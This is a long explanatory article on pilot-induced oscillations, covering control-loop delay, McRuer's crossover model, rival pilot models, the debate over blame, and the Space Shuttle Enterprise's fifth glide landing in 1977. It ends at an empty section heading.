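# Pilot-induced oscillation as a precedent for unstable coupling between people and automation

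## What is a pilot-induced oscillation, and whose fault is it?

A pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) is an unwanted, often growing swing of an aircraft caused by the pilot and aircraft repeatedly reacting to each other. The nose rises, the pilot pushes it down, it drops too far, and the pilot pulls it back up. Because of its timing, each correction adds to the next swing. This can happen even with a stable aircraft and an expert pilot. Pilots have had this problem since the time of the Wright brothers, and it wrecked new fighters as late as the 1990s.

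One of the best-recorded cases took place on 26 January 1960 in an early version of the T-38, an American jet trainer. *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a report by a US National Research Council committee that studied the problem for NASA, uses this flight as its first example, partly because the aircraft's instruments logged everything and partly because the oscillation was about as violent as one can be without breaking up the aircraft. The T-38 had a stability augmentation system, a device that senses the aircraft's motion and moves the control surfaces to damp it. At high speed, this system and the aircraft began to oscillate together in pitch, in small, quick movements, while the pilot was putting no force on the stick. The pilot switched the system off and took over to steady the nose. A new oscillation then built up at 1.2 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). In about one cycle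 it reached ±5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity in each direction. It then grew more slowly to ±8 g, close to the limits of the design, and ended when the pilot let go of the stick.

### The loop

Two oscillations happened on that flight. The first was between the aircraft and its own stability system. Only the second was a PIO, because it depended on the pilot, as the way it ended shows.

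A pilot and an aircraft form a feedback loop, in which the result of each action prompts the next. The pilot compares where the nose is with where it should be and moves the stick, the aircraft responds, and the pilot sees the new error and moves the stick again. Engineers call this "closed-loop" flying. Few tasks demand such continuous correction with full attention, and skilled pilots mostly apply practiced inputs that suit the maneuver.

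How such a loop behaves depends largely on pilot gain and phase lag. Pilot gain is how large a correction the pilot makes for an error of a given size. In cruise, a pilot may let the nose wander by a degree and then ease it back, but a few feet above a runway the same pilot corrects the same error firmly and at once, which is high gain. Phase lag is how far a response trails its input, measured as a fraction of a 360-degree cycle. A fixed delay therefore adds more phase lag when the swing is faster. A tenth of a second is about 7 degrees of a slow swing at 0.2 Hz, but 43 degrees at the T-38's 1.2 Hz. Once the lags around the loop add up to 180 degrees, or half a cycle, the motion has reversed by the time the correction takes effect, so the correction adds to the swing. If the correction also moves the nose at least as far as the error that prompted it, the swing cannot die away.

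This can happen even when nobody is slow or clumsy. The pilot's nerves and muscles take time to respond, and so do the hydraulic actuators that drive the control surfaces, the electronic filters and the computers. Engineers often combine these delays into a single figure, the effective delay.

The pilot experiences the airframe and its flight control system as one thing, the effective aircraft. On the T-38, that system included a bobweight, a mass in the control linkage that makes the stick heavier as g increases. The bobweight and the linkage around it made the aircraft respond differently to large stick movements than to small ones, so a pilot who had learned how it responded in gentle flight could not rely on that experience in a violent upset.

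Fly-by-wire widens the scope for such differences. The stick sends signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces, so software determines much of how the aircraft responds. The National Research Council committee pointed to two side effects. First, there is typically a delay of tenths of a second between the movement of the stick and that of the surface. Second, the pilot loses a warning that some older hydraulic controls gave, where the stick resisted further movement when a surface was already moving as fast as it could. A fly-by-wire stick gives no direct sign of this.

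### Which oscillations count

The US Department of Defense's flying qualities standard defines PIOs as "sustained or uncontrollable oscillations resulting from efforts of the pilot to control the aircraft". Taken literally, that covers almost any oscillation that occurs while the pilot is at the controls. *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting* (Klyde, 2022) narrows the definition to oscillations in which the pilot's input is about 180 degrees out of phase with the aircraft's attitude, rotation rate or acceleration, and which are large enough for the pilot to notice and for the task to suffer.

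The last condition matters because small oscillations are common. A student pilot learning to land will typically balloon up and down for a cycle or two, and Klyde does not count this as a PIO. The National Research Council committee attributed many such cases to pilots who had not yet adapted to the aircraft. In 7 of the 15 oscillation incidents during tests of the Saab J-35 fighter in 1960, the pilot was flying the type for the first time. Releasing the stick stops the oscillation, and practice helps prevent it from recurring. Pilots also produce "bobbles", which are brief, mild oscillations that come from a moment of too much gain and fade by themselves.

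Practice does not give this protection in severe cases. A pilot who knows both the aircraft and the task well may suddenly need very precise or forceful control, at a moment when letting go may be impossible. Klyde distinguishes a harmless oscillation, in which the pilot is in charge of the motion, from a real PIO, in which the motion forces the pilot to drop the original task and deal with the oscillation. The YF-22 test pilot caught in a PIO in 1992 thought something on the aircraft had broken.

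This criterion is awkward for engineers because the two kinds can look identical in recorded data, and only the pilot can tell them apart. Test programs therefore rely on pilots' ratings. The Cooper-Harper scale rates an aircraft's handling in a given task from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). The PIO tendency scale runs from 1 (no tendency toward unwanted motions) to 6 (ordinary control can set off a growing oscillation, which the pilot can stop only by releasing or freezing the stick). One rating can change without the other. Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, describe a 1997 flight experiment in which one simulated aircraft received a 4 for handling and a 2 for PIO tendency. When its elevator's speed was capped at 20 degrees per second, the handling rating improved to 2, because the cap softened an abrupt response, while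 the PIO rating stayed at 2.

PIOs belong to a wider class called aircraft-pilot coupling, which covers every unwanted motion that results from an anomalous interaction between pilot and aircraft. The class also includes divergences, in which the aircraft departs from the intended path without oscillating. The committee gives the second crash of the Swedish JAS 39 fighter, in 1993, as an example. Divergences are harder to study than oscillations, and investigators had identified very few of them by 1997.

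### What a severe case needs

McRuer (1995), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior*, treated severe PIOs as the combined product of pilot behavior, the effective aircraft and a precursor event. McRuer also developed the crossover model, a rule for how pilots adapt to whatever they are flying. The committee kept the same three factors: a pilot controlling tightly in a demanding task, an effective aircraft with a deficiency, and a trigger.

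An aircraft can fly for months with a dangerous flaw and show no sign of it because the oscillation needs a trigger. The trigger can be a gust, an obstacle on the runway, or a change inside the system, such as an autopilot disconnecting while the aircraft is out of trim, a switch of control mode, or a pilot taking over manually. All of these involve a mismatch between how the pilot is controlling the aircraft and how the aircraft now responds. On the T-38, the stability system's malfunction and disconnection upset the aircraft, and the pilot's attempt to steady the nose closed the feedback loop.

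Severe PIOs usually fall between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from one swing every five seconds to three per second. At that speed the pilot has little time to think and can react chiefly to the aircraft's attitude, its accelerations and the feel of the stick. Below about 1 Hz the aircraft moves more or less as a rigid body. Toward the upper end of the range, bending in its structure starts to matter, as happened with the long wing of the Voyager in 1986 and with CH-53E helicopters carrying heavy loads on slings, some of which dropped their loads. The V-22 tiltrotor was an exception to the usual range, with a pilot-involved oscillation at 4.2 Hz.

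Engineers sort PIOs into three categories according to how far the system departs from simple proportion:

- **Category I** events are essentially linear: twice the input gives twice the response, and neither pilot nor aircraft changes its behavior during the event. Too much lag is a common cause, and so is an aircraft that is too sensitive or too sluggish. Some are trivial and some are severe.
- **Category II** events are those in which a control surface reaches its top speed or the end of its travel. Top speed is the more important case. In this state, rate limiting, the surface falls behind the command, so that a larger demand brings more lag.
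- **Category III** events involve a transition: the effective aircraft, or the pilot's way of controlling it, changes partway through. The pilot is then flying one aircraft with habits that fit another. The committee put the T-38 here.

According to Klyde, Category I dominates in flight research, where experimenters set out to provoke oscillations, but is the least common in operational flying. Category II accounts for most severe events. Category III is rare and always severe. Klyde and Mitchell add that some researchers speak of a fourth category for interactions with a bending structure, so the scheme is a working convention, organized around the methods analysts have for each kind of problem.

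### The question of blame

The case for blaming the pilot is stronger than people usually assume. A PIO occurs only while someone is trying to control the aircraft. Without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft and its flight control system together ordinarily remain stable, so those inputs keep the oscillation going. In the T-38 case, the oscillation stopped when the pilot stopped trying to control the aircraft. Nearly half of the J-35 incidents happened to pilots new to the type, which looks like a matter of skill. Investigators who study the recordings can often find a sequence of actions that would have avoided the event in the same aircraft. If the pilot could have avoided the oscillation but did not, "pilot error" seems a fair description, and accident reports have often used it.

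The National Research Council committee accepted most of this but still rejected the verdict. Typically, no pilot could identify and fly in real time the way out that an analyst finds at a desk, especially when the aircraft's responses are misleading. Letting go is not a general remedy either, because a pilot close to the ground may have to keep some control while trying to recover, and so cannot lower the gain that sustains the oscillation. The J-35 figures mostly concern the learning kind of oscillation and provide little evidence about a catastrophic PIO involving a well-adapted pilot.

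The oscillation stops if the pilot stops controlling the aircraft, but it may never start if the same pilot flies in the same way without the excess lag. Neither the pilot nor the lag can be singled out as the cause, because the instability comes from their combination. The pilot and the designers do differ in what they could have done beforehand. A difficult landing requires tight control from the pilot, while excessive lag is a flaw that designers can find and remove.

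The committee concluded that most severe events result from deficiencies in the aircraft's design, above all in the flight control system. It therefore adopted "aircraft-pilot coupling" as its general term, which does not presume that the pilot is to blame and also covers divergences, and it took PIO to stand for "pilot-involved oscillation". The conclusion about design rests on expert judgment, and many of the older events on the committee's list are poorly documented. It is probably still right about the severe cases, because engineers often cured the tendency by modifying the aircraft.

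The older view, that the pilot is at fault, has persisted among airline pilots. Malmquist (2012), a captain on the MD-11 airliner, wrote in *aircraft pilot coupling apc pio* that most pilots who have heard of PIO blame it on poor piloting, and that airlines do not teach pilots to recognize or recover from it. The word "induced" does harm here, because a pilot who thinks that only bad pilots get into these oscillations has little reason to expect one. The word is still in use, though Klyde uses it without suggesting that the pilot is at fault.

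### The fly-by-wire record

Weak piloting is probably not the main cause of PIOs, since test pilots were among the first to experience them. Almost every aircraft with partial or full fly-by-wire control that the committee reviewed had at least one aircraft-pilot coupling event during development. These included the Space Shuttle, the F-16 and F-18 fighters, the YF-22 and JAS 39, the B-2 bomber, the C-17 transport and two airliners, the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 777. The YF-16, prototype of the F-16, made an unplanned first flight in 1974 during what was meant to be a high-speed taxi test. The 777 had several PIOs in its 1995 flight tests, including one set off at touchdown when the wing spoilers deployed.

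The evidence varies in quality. The A320 entry, for instance, lists undocumented events that reportedly took place. The list also cannot show how often such events happen per flight, and the committee described severe ones as rare. The committee did not think fly-by-wire was inherently more prone to them than older controls. It explained that the technology was new and some side effects were unexplored, and noted that fly-by-wire's flexibility had also let engineers correct the problems they found. Klyde expects the issue to return with electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, which may pass through three or more control modes between hover and cruise.

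Pilot-induced oscillations are relevant to designers of trust-based autonomy allocation, in which a machine estimates how much its operator trusts it and divides control accordingly. The operator and the machine each adjust to the other, as a pilot and an aircraft do. Such a system would also routinely involve manual takeovers and mode switches, which aviation engineers list among the triggers of these oscillations. Test pilots and carefully engineered aircraft fell into oscillations that neither would have shown alone, so testing the operator and the machine separately may miss the same kind of fault.

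## Why can a stable aircraft and a skilled pilot be unstable together?

A pilot must correct errors strongly to hold an aircraft precisely, but the delay in the control loop limits how strongly the pilot can correct before the corrections amplify the oscillation. McRuer's crossover model quantifies that limit using only the effective delay and one measure of how tightly the pilot controls the aircraft.

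Engineers once doubted that such a rule could exist. Crowley and Skan, writing for Britain's Aeronautical Research Committee before the Second World War, thought a mathematical study of piloted flight was almost impossible because a pilot would change methods from one machine to the next without noticing. In *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, McRuer and Krendel (1974) accepted that pilots adapt to each aircraft, but described a regularity in how they do it, which makes pilot and aircraft together behave in much the same way each time.

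### The tracking experiments

McRuer and Krendel illustrate this with recordings of a professional instructor pilot. The pilot watched a screen that displayed only the error, the gap between a moving target and the controlled object. The target moved seemingly at random, so the pilot could not anticipate it. The pilot held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger and tried to keep the error at zero while a computer simulated different kinds of vehicle in turn.

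When the stick set the object's speed, the pilot's stick movements looked like a rescaled copy of the error, delayed by 0.14 seconds. When the stick set the object's acceleration, the pilot responded instead to how fast the error was changing, with a delay of 0.43 seconds. Control engineers call responding to the rate of change "lead", because the rate of change of a regular swing peaks a quarter of a cycle before the swing does. When the stick set the object's position, the pilot responded to the accumulated error, which smooths the response and adds lag.

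| What the stick sets | Flight example | What the stick movements followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Attitude control with an attitude-command system | Accumulated error | 0.18 s |
| Speed | Attitude control with a rate-command system | Error | 0.14 s |
| Speed, after a short lag | Roll control of a conventional aircraft | Error plus its rate of change | 0.16 s |
| Acceleration | Attitude control of a spacecraft with its damper off | Rate of change of error | 0.43 s |
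| Speed, with a tendency to diverge | Heading control by rudder | Error | 0.07 s |
| Speed, with a lag and a tendency to diverge | Pitch control of an unstable aircraft | Error plus its rate of change | 0.20 s |

The position figure comes from a different person, a relatively untrained non-pilot. All the delays are approximate, because McRuer and Krendel found them by sliding one trace over another until they lined up.

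What the cases have in common appears when the pilot's response and the vehicle's are combined. An integrator is anything whose input sets how fast its output changes, as a tap sets how fast a bath fills. A vehicle whose stick sets acceleration integrates twice, from acceleration to speed and from speed to position. The pilot's lead cancels one of these integrations and leaves the other. A vehicle whose stick sets position does not integrate at all, so the operator supplies the integration. Either way, the loop contains one integration and one delay:

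pilot × aircraft ≈ ω_c · e^(−τs) / s

Dividing by s represents integration, and e^(−τs) a delay of τ seconds. The crossover frequency, ω_c, measures how tightly the pilot controls the vehicle. A swing at this frequency comes back from one trip around the loop at its original size, while slower swings come back larger and faster ones smaller. The frequency is measured in radians per second (rad/s), and one cycle per second is 6.28 rad/s. A pilot who doubles the size of every correction doubles ω_c. For the two diverging vehicles in the table, the formula holds only for swings that are fast compared with the divergence.

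Many laboratories have since checked the pattern with better methods than sliding traces. McRuer and Krendel list nineteen sets of measurements, starting with the engineer Arnold Tustin's wartime work on gun turrets. In one later set, operators had a crossover frequency of 4.75 rad/s and a delay of 0.18 seconds when controlling speed, compared with 3.25 rad/s and 0.33 seconds when controlling acceleration. The model fits well near ω_c and poorly at much lower or higher frequencies, but this usually matters little because the loop's stability depends mostly on behavior near ω_c.

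The measurements also show that pilots respond more slowly when an aircraft requires them to supply lead, so part of the pilot's delay is due to the aircraft.

### Where the limit comes from

Suppose a steady swing of frequency ω travels once around the loop. The integrator multiplies its size by ω_c/ω and makes it lag by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. The delay leaves its size unchanged but adds 57.3·ω·τ degrees of lag, where 57.3 is the number of degrees in a radian.

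A correction reinforces the swing when the total lag reaches 180 degrees. The integrator accounts for 90 of these, so the delay has to supply the other 90, which it does at the frequency ω = π/(2τ). What happens to a swing at that frequency depends on its size after one trip. If ω_c/ω is below 1, the swing returns smaller each time and dies away. If it is above 1, the swing grows. The stability limit is where the ratio equals 1:

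ω_c · τ = π/2

A swing at ω_c keeps its size and lags by 90 + 57.3·ω_c·τ degrees, so the phase margin, the lag still available before 180 degrees, is 90 − 57.3·ω_c·τ degrees. At the stability limit, the delay takes up exactly a quarter of a cycle, so the oscillation has a period of 4τ.

The National Research Council's *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples* (1997) uses a total delay of about 0.3 seconds for a pilot in an aircraft with excellent handling. This puts the stability limit at 5.2 rad/s. A pilot controlling at 3.5 rad/s then has a phase margin of about 30 degrees and a gain margin of 1.5, meaning corrections could be 1.5 times as strong before the loop reached that limit.

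Adding 0.15 seconds of delay between the stick and the control surfaces lowers the limit to 3.5 rad/s, and the pilot is already at that limit. Once a swing starts, it repeats every 1.8 seconds and does not die away. The loop has become unstable, even though the pilot is flying exactly as before, in a way that worked well with the shorter delay. The aircraft is still stable on its own, since the delay has no effect when nobody is moving the stick.

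The National Research Council reports that pilots in demanding tracking tasks typically work close to the limit, with a gain margin of only about 1.5. They have good reason to, because tighter control is more accurate. For targets that move slowly compared with the pilot's delay, McRuer and Krendel derive an average squared error of one third of (ω_i/ω_c)², as a fraction of the target's average squared movement, where ω_i is the highest frequency in the target's motion. Doubling ω_c therefore halves the typical error. But above ω_c·τ = 0.37, or 1.2 rad/s with a delay of 0.3 seconds, every disturbance sets off an oscillation, which is heavily damped just above this threshold and takes longer to settle as the pilot tightens control further.

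A pilot's margin against instability also varies. McRuer and Krendel found that the phase margin shrinks as the target moves more slowly, and they infer that it is close to zero when the target hardly moves. Small signals keep circulating in the control loop for as long as the operator is actively controlling. When the target moves faster, the operator's muscles tense, which shortens the delay and restores some margin. If the target moves too fast to follow, operators reduce their gain and accept larger errors, which a pilot about to touch down may not be able to do.

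### Two aircraft that differ in lag

The National Research Council committee compared two effective aircraft that pilots had rated in flight tests. Both had the same basic pitch response, with a natural frequency of 2.41 rad/s, but one had much more lag at high frequencies. The committee treated the pilot as a pure gain with no delay, so the stability limit depends only on the aircraft. The limit is the frequency at which the aircraft's attitude trails the stick by half a cycle.

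| | Low-lag aircraft | High-lag aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Stability limit | 6.17 rad/s | 3.54 rad/s |
| Frequency at which lag reaches 135 degrees | 3.03 rad/s | 2.14 rad/s |
| Phase delay (how fast lag builds up near the limit, as a time) | 0.054 s | 0.19 s |
| Cooper-Harper ratings | 2, 2, 3 | 8, 10, 8 |
| PIO tendency ratings | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4 |

Higher ratings are worse on both scales. Pilots had several pilot-induced oscillations in the high-lag aircraft, and the committee attributed all of that aircraft's problems to the extra lag. It estimated that a pilot could control the low-lag aircraft about 1.75 times as precisely as the high-lag one.

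Lag also narrows the range of gains that a pilot can use. Too little gain barely affects the aircraft's pitching motion, and too much makes the loop oscillate. From its analysis of severe cases, the committee suggested that the upper end of this range should be at least three times the lower end. In the high-lag aircraft it was only about twice, so a pilot who raises the gain because the response feels too loose will soon make the loop oscillate.

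The committee chose these two aircraft as an illustration, and three ratings for each are not much evidence, but a larger set supports the same point. In *Unified Theory for Aircraft Handling Qualities and Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling*, Hess (1997) analyzed 32 configurations that pilots had flown in two research aircraft with adjustable handling. Judging by the average ratings, the committee's pair is probably among them. Hess had trouble modeling the configuration that seems to be the high-lag aircraft, because small changes in the pilot's gain caused implausibly large changes in the stability margins. Across the whole set, poor handling ratings and high PIO ratings generally went together.

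### People are not linear

The crossover model is linear, so twice the error brings twice the correction. But people ignore small errors, get tired, learn, and sometimes jab at the stick. In McRuer and Krendel's own data, operators controlling acceleration moved the stick in pulses that clustered around two values, one on each side of center. A linear controller following the same kind of random target would have produced a bell curve around the center.

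Engineers answer this objection with a method that Tustin introduced during the Second World War, which splits the operator's response into two parts. The describing function is the linear rule that best accounts for the response to a particular input, and the remnant is the rest. To separate them, an experimenter can build the target's motion from a few known frequencies. Stick activity at those frequencies mostly reflects the describing function, and activity at other frequencies belongs to the remnant. The remnant disturbs the loop as noise would, but the gain and lag that determine the stability limit come from the describing function. The calculation can therefore work even for a nonlinear operator, provided that the linear part of the response dominates and stays the same.

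The crossover model is good evidence of how close to the limit a well-adapted pilot flies, but much weaker evidence of what the pilot does once the aircraft is swinging violently. McRuer and Krendel state that each describing function is valid only for the situation in which it was measured. Their data came mostly from well-trained, motivated men giving the task their full attention in undisturbed surroundings, which is a different situation from a sudden upset near the ground. They regard the results as close to the best a pilot can do.

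Researchers still fit linear models to people and still disagree about what those models should reproduce. In *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification*, Bonner and Kirchner (2026) looked for a pilot model that reproduced the vehicle's path when connected to the vehicle. They argue against fitting a model to the pilot's stick movements, and give an example in which a model fitted that way failed to bring a simulated quadcopter to its target. From six 15-second runs, three to a target 10 meters away and three to one 20 meters away, they found a single six-parameter linear model that described all six runs.

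Their argument makes sense for stability, because a small error in a model's timing can decide whether the loop settles or oscillates. But the evidence is thin. They showed that the model matched the runs used to build it, and the model contains no explicit delay. Rabiee, Mousavi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Reference-Command Preview on Human-in-the-Loop Control Behavior*, also point out that very different control strategies can produce similar motion, so matching the vehicle's path does not show that the model controls it as the person did.

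### Ways of controlling

The crossover model describes compensatory control, in which the pilot reacts only to the error, but pilots often have other information to use. In pursuit control, the pilot sees the target's movement separately from the aircraft's and can respond to it directly, before an error develops. In precognitive control, the pilot recognizes the situation and carries out a practiced sequence with little correction. McRuer and Krendel treat the three as stages of a single progression, in which the operator uses more and more of the structure in the task. Their experiments needed random-looking targets because an operator who noticed a pattern would have stopped behaving in a purely compensatory way.

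Rabiee and colleagues measured how much seeing a marker's upcoming path helps people follow it. In the study, 44 people used a steering wheel to keep an object on a screen lined up with a moving marker. Each person did 40 one-minute trials, each with a new, unpredictable path. One group saw only the marker's current position, while three others also saw its path for the next 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

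Without preview, people's average error on the last trial was only 6% lower than if they had left the wheel alone. With one second of preview, it was 57% lower. The object left the screen in 15% of trials without preview and in 4% with one second of preview, though leaving the screen does not necessarily indicate an oscillation. The researchers fitted separate models to each person's reactions to the error and to their anticipation of the marker. These models suggest that preview let people make up for their own delay and work out roughly which wheel movement would produce the motion they wanted. Having any preview clearly helped, but the differences in final error between the three preview groups were too small to be statistically reliable.

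Anticipation can thus overcome some of the limits that delay imposes on an operator. But a gust or a fault comes without warning, so a pilot who has been flying largely by anticipation has to go back to reacting to errors just when those errors are large.

A fourth way of controlling, which engineers call synchronous control, can keep a PIO going. A regular oscillation is easy to predict, so as it develops, the pilot may stop reacting to each error and start moving the stick in time with the swing. The pilot then acts as a pure gain, with practically no delay.

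Removing the pilot's delay does not necessarily end the oscillation. At the frequency where the aircraft's attitude lags the stick by half a cycle, even instant corrections add to the swing, and if the gain is high enough, they sustain it. In the committee's high-lag aircraft, this would happen at 3.54 rad/s, or one swing every 1.8 seconds.

Flight recordings fit this description. The flight control engineer John Gibson, quoted in the National Research Council's *Simulation and Analysis of the Pilot-Vehicle System* (1997), reported that pilots in a PIO reverse the stick at the peaks of the aircraft's attitude. In an experimental fly-by-wire Jaguar fighter, the oscillation tended toward the half-cycle frequency even when the movements were tiny. With a conventional stick, the pilot's movements are smooth waves, while a very short, light stick encourages abrupt switching from one side to the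 other. Gibson thought it unrealistic to expect a subtle strategy from a pilot whose aircraft is pitching wildly close to the ground.

### Rival accounts of the pilot

Engineers agree more about what makes an aircraft prone to PIO than about what the pilot does during an oscillation. Several models of pilot behavior are alternatives to the crossover model or are meant to explain what it leaves out.

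The optimal control model assumes that a trained pilot does as well as human limitations allow. The analyst specifies the pilot's delay, the noise in the pilot's perception and movements, and how much the pilot cares about error compared with effort. A computer then finds the best possible control under those conditions. The model works well for tasks that involve several instruments and controls at once. *Prediction of aircraft handling qualities using analytical models of the human pilot* simplifies the method and uses it to derive a criterion for susceptibility to PIO. The model is less suited to explaining how an oscillation happens, because a pilot who optimizes with an accurate picture of the aircraft will normally keep the loop stable. An oscillation can grow only if something disrupts the pilot's optimization or makes that picture inaccurate.

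Hess's structural model includes such a breakdown. In normal flying, according to Hess, pilots adjust their control mainly by feeling the position of the stick and their arm, using a learned internal model of the aircraft. A trigger can make the pilot fall back on the habits of a beginner in an unfamiliar aircraft. The pilot then ignores the internal model and the feel of the stick, and only tries to stop the error from changing. Hess calculated that only a narrow range of gains works in this state, because the pilot cannot control the error at lower gains and the loop becomes unstable at higher ones. This would explain why a PIO is hard to stop once it has begun.

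Hess used the model to sort the 32 test configurations into three levels of handling and three of PIO tendency, and misplaced only one configuration in each sorting. The result is less impressive because Hess drew the boundaries between the levels to fit those same 32 configurations. Predicting the frequency of an oscillation is a harder test. For one configuration, the model predicted 3.26 rad/s and the flight test recorded 3.3, an agreement that Hess called probably fortuitous. For another, the model predicted 3.1 rad/s and the flight test recorded 2.2. Hess concluded that it would be better to predict a range of frequencies.

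Hess's account and synchronous control predict similar stick timing, so the timing does not settle which is right. In a flight recording that Hess examined, the stick force peaked just before the aircraft's attitude did. A synchronous pilot, who follows attitude without delay, would produce nearly that pattern. A pilot who follows the rate of change of attitude would start a quarter of a cycle ahead, but the delays in Hess's model cancel most of that lead at the frequency of the oscillation, so the force again peaks near the peak in attitude.

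All of these models assume that the pilot is trying to hold something at a chosen value. Gray (2005), an instructor at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, objected in *Boundary-Avoidance Tracking* that this did not match what pilots remember of dangerous PIOs. One experienced test pilot described trying to avoid the ground, then trying to avoid losing control at low altitude, then trying to avoid the ground again. Gray proposed that pilots in this position are reacting to whichever limit they are about to cross, rather than aiming at a target.

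In Gray's model, the strength of the reaction depends on the time left before the aircraft reaches the limit, which is its distance from the limit divided by its speed toward it. Above a time t_min the pilot does not react. Below a shorter time t_max the pilot applies the largest correction he or she is willing to make. In between, the correction grows steadily as a fraction of that maximum:

(t_min − time left) / (t_min − t_max)

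In the more successful runs of Gray's experiment, t_min was typically 2.8 seconds and t_max was 0.3 seconds. A pilot 20 feet above a minimum altitude and sinking at 5 feet per second has four seconds left and, with these values, does not react. At 10 feet per second, the pilot uses about a third of the maximum correction, and at 20 feet per second almost three quarters. The pilot's gain can therefore rise steeply within a second or two, but a loop with a gain margin of 1.5 becomes unstable if its gain rises by more than 50%. When Gray placed limits on both sides of a simulated vehicle and moved them closer together, small changes in the settings made swings that had died away grow explosively instead, with the stick going from stop to stop.

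Gray tested the idea in a simulator on eight people with widely varying flying experience. They followed the altitude of a lead aircraft while upper and lower limits closed in by 25% every minute, and a run ended as soon as they crossed one. Most runs ended in a PIO. People who were willing to move the stick further tended to have shorter runs. The model often reproduced the final stick movements well, but Gray had adjusted its four parameters by hand for each run, and most participants already knew about the theory. The model also predicts full correction until the aircraft is back inside the limit, but the participants eased off soon after crossing it. Gray suggested they did this because nothing was really at stake.

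The experiment makes it plausible that pilots sometimes fly this way, but it cannot show how many real PIOs began like that. Xia, Liu and colleagues took up the idea and built a helicopter flight simulation around it in *Triggering and detection of pilot-induced oscillations in boundary avoidance-tracking tasks*.

Pilots need the reaction that Gray describes in order to survive. In Gray's computer model, it usually worked when delays were short and the vehicle was well damped, but longer delays readily turned it into an oscillation.

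## What happened on the Space Shuttle's fifth glide flight?

Four years before the Space Shuttle first went into orbit, NASA tested whether pilots could land it. The prototype, *Enterprise*, had no engines, so a modified Boeing 747 carried it up and released it within gliding distance of Edwards Air Force Base in California. The crew had one chance to land. The first four landings, on the dry lakebed, went well, and pilots rated its pitch control about 2 on the Cooper-Harper scale, close to the best possible. During the fifth, on 26 October 1977, an oscillation began in pitch and spread to roll, and the two together lasted more than 12 seconds.

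*Enterprise* was much the same vehicle on its fifth flight as on its fourth. Engineers had removed a streamlined tail cone after the third flight, so the fourth crew had already landed without it. The new requirement on the fifth flight was to touch down at a particular spot on a concrete runway.

### The landing

Fred Haise, an Apollo 13 astronaut, flew *Enterprise*, with Gordon Fullerton as the other pilot. *Simulator Study of the Effect of Control-System Time Delays* (Riley and Miller, 1980) describes the vehicle as higher and faster than planned on its approach. Haise used the speed brake and pitch control to reach the landing spot, and a pitch oscillation developed. One main wheel then touched down first and tipped the vehicle sideways. When Haise corrected, a second oscillation began in roll.

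*Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation* (Smith, 1981) gives the flight measurements. Haise was moving the stick through more than 20 degrees from peak to peak at about 0.5 Hz, or one cycle every two seconds. The elevons, the control surfaces along the back of the wing, traveled about 15 degrees, and the pitch rate varied by 7 degrees per second from peak to peak. The pitch oscillation stayed the same size. The recordings show that the elevons reached the flight computers' limit of 20 degrees per second. Moving smoothly through 15 degrees and back every two seconds would have required a top speed of about 24 degrees per second.

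Accounts differ on how the oscillations ended. According to Riley and Miller, both stopped when Haise released the stick. Tomayko (2000) writes in *Computers Take Flight*, a history of NASA's fly-by-wire research, that the vehicle bounced and rolled for a few cycles until it had too little energy left to stay in the air. Riley and Miller's account is probably more reliable because they wrote closer to the event and drew on the analysis of the flight records, though both things could have happened within the same few seconds.

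Haise was trying to control how fast *Enterprise* was sinking by changing its pitch attitude. Powers explains in *Low-Speed Longitudinal Orbiter Flying Qualities* why this was hard. Raising the nose requires tilting the elevons upward, which reduces the lift on the wing, so the orbiter at first accelerates downward. The pilot also sits near the point around which the vehicle rotates and feels nothing for about half a second. The poor view from the high cockpit also made height difficult to judge near the ground. *Analyses of shuttle orbiter approach and landing conditions* therefore treats the landing as a problem of controlling path and attitude together.

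### How the trouble spread to roll

Most aircraft use separate surfaces to control pitch and roll, but the orbiter's elevons controlled both. They moved together to pitch the nose and in opposite directions to roll the vehicle. Because hydraulic flow was limited, the designers capped the elevons' speed in software and gave pitch commands first use of the available speed.

During the oscillation, Haise's pitch commands used all of the elevons' available speed, so when he moved the stick sideways after the first wheel touched, the shuttle did not respond in roll for almost 0.8 seconds. In an oscillation that repeats every two seconds, that delay is about 140 degrees of phase lag, so his correction took effect when the roll was already well on its way to reversing. The roll and pitch oscillations had nearly the same frequency.

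The engineers who analyzed the flight records concluded that this lockout was the main cause of the roll oscillation, and Smith also attributed the roll problem to the control system. On that reading, Haise's original control problem was in pitch, and the software added a second one in roll. NASA later changed the software so that some roll control was always available.

### Where the delay came from

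Most of the engineers who studied the pitch oscillation attributed it to delay. Some of the delay came from the digital computers, which read the stick's position only 12.5 times a second, so a movement could go undetected for up to 0.08 seconds. The computers then needed time to calculate a command. Powers also attributes delay to the actuators that drove the elevons and to the electronic filters, which smoothed the signals and kept the control system from reacting to structural vibrations. The filters were necessary because the system corrected the vehicle's motion so strongly.

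Published figures for the total range from 0.2 to 0.38 seconds. Alford (2004), in *How Compensation in Test and Evaluation Affects Aircraft Acquisition*, an opinion article by an Air Force test pilot, gives 0.27 seconds. These figures look like disagreements, but they mostly measure different things:

| Delay | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Waiting and computing time only, with filters and actuators modeled separately | Smith |
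| 0.2–0.3 s | From stick movement to elevon movement | Tomayko |
| About 0.235 s | From stick movement to pitch response, with all lags combined into one effective delay | Powers |
| 0.27 s | "Time delay in the flight control system", with no start or end point given | Alford |
| Up to 0.38 s | Highest estimate of the effective delay inside the automatic pitch-control loop | Smith |
| About 0.5 s | From stick movement to the first motion the pilot can feel | Powers |

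Most of these figures fit a delay of about a quarter of a second between stick and response. The 0.38 seconds is an upper estimate that Smith took from an Air Force evaluation of the landing tests, and Smith says only that this much delay may have been present. It also applies to a delay inside the loop in which the orbiter's computers compared the commanded pitch rate with the actual one and moved the elevons to remove the difference. A delay there is more harmful because it slows the computers' corrections as well as the pilot's. Smith calculated that a 0.4-second delay in that loop would make the vehicle highly susceptible to oscillation at about 3 rad/s, close to the frequency of Haise's stick movements.

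### How much delay a pilot could tolerate

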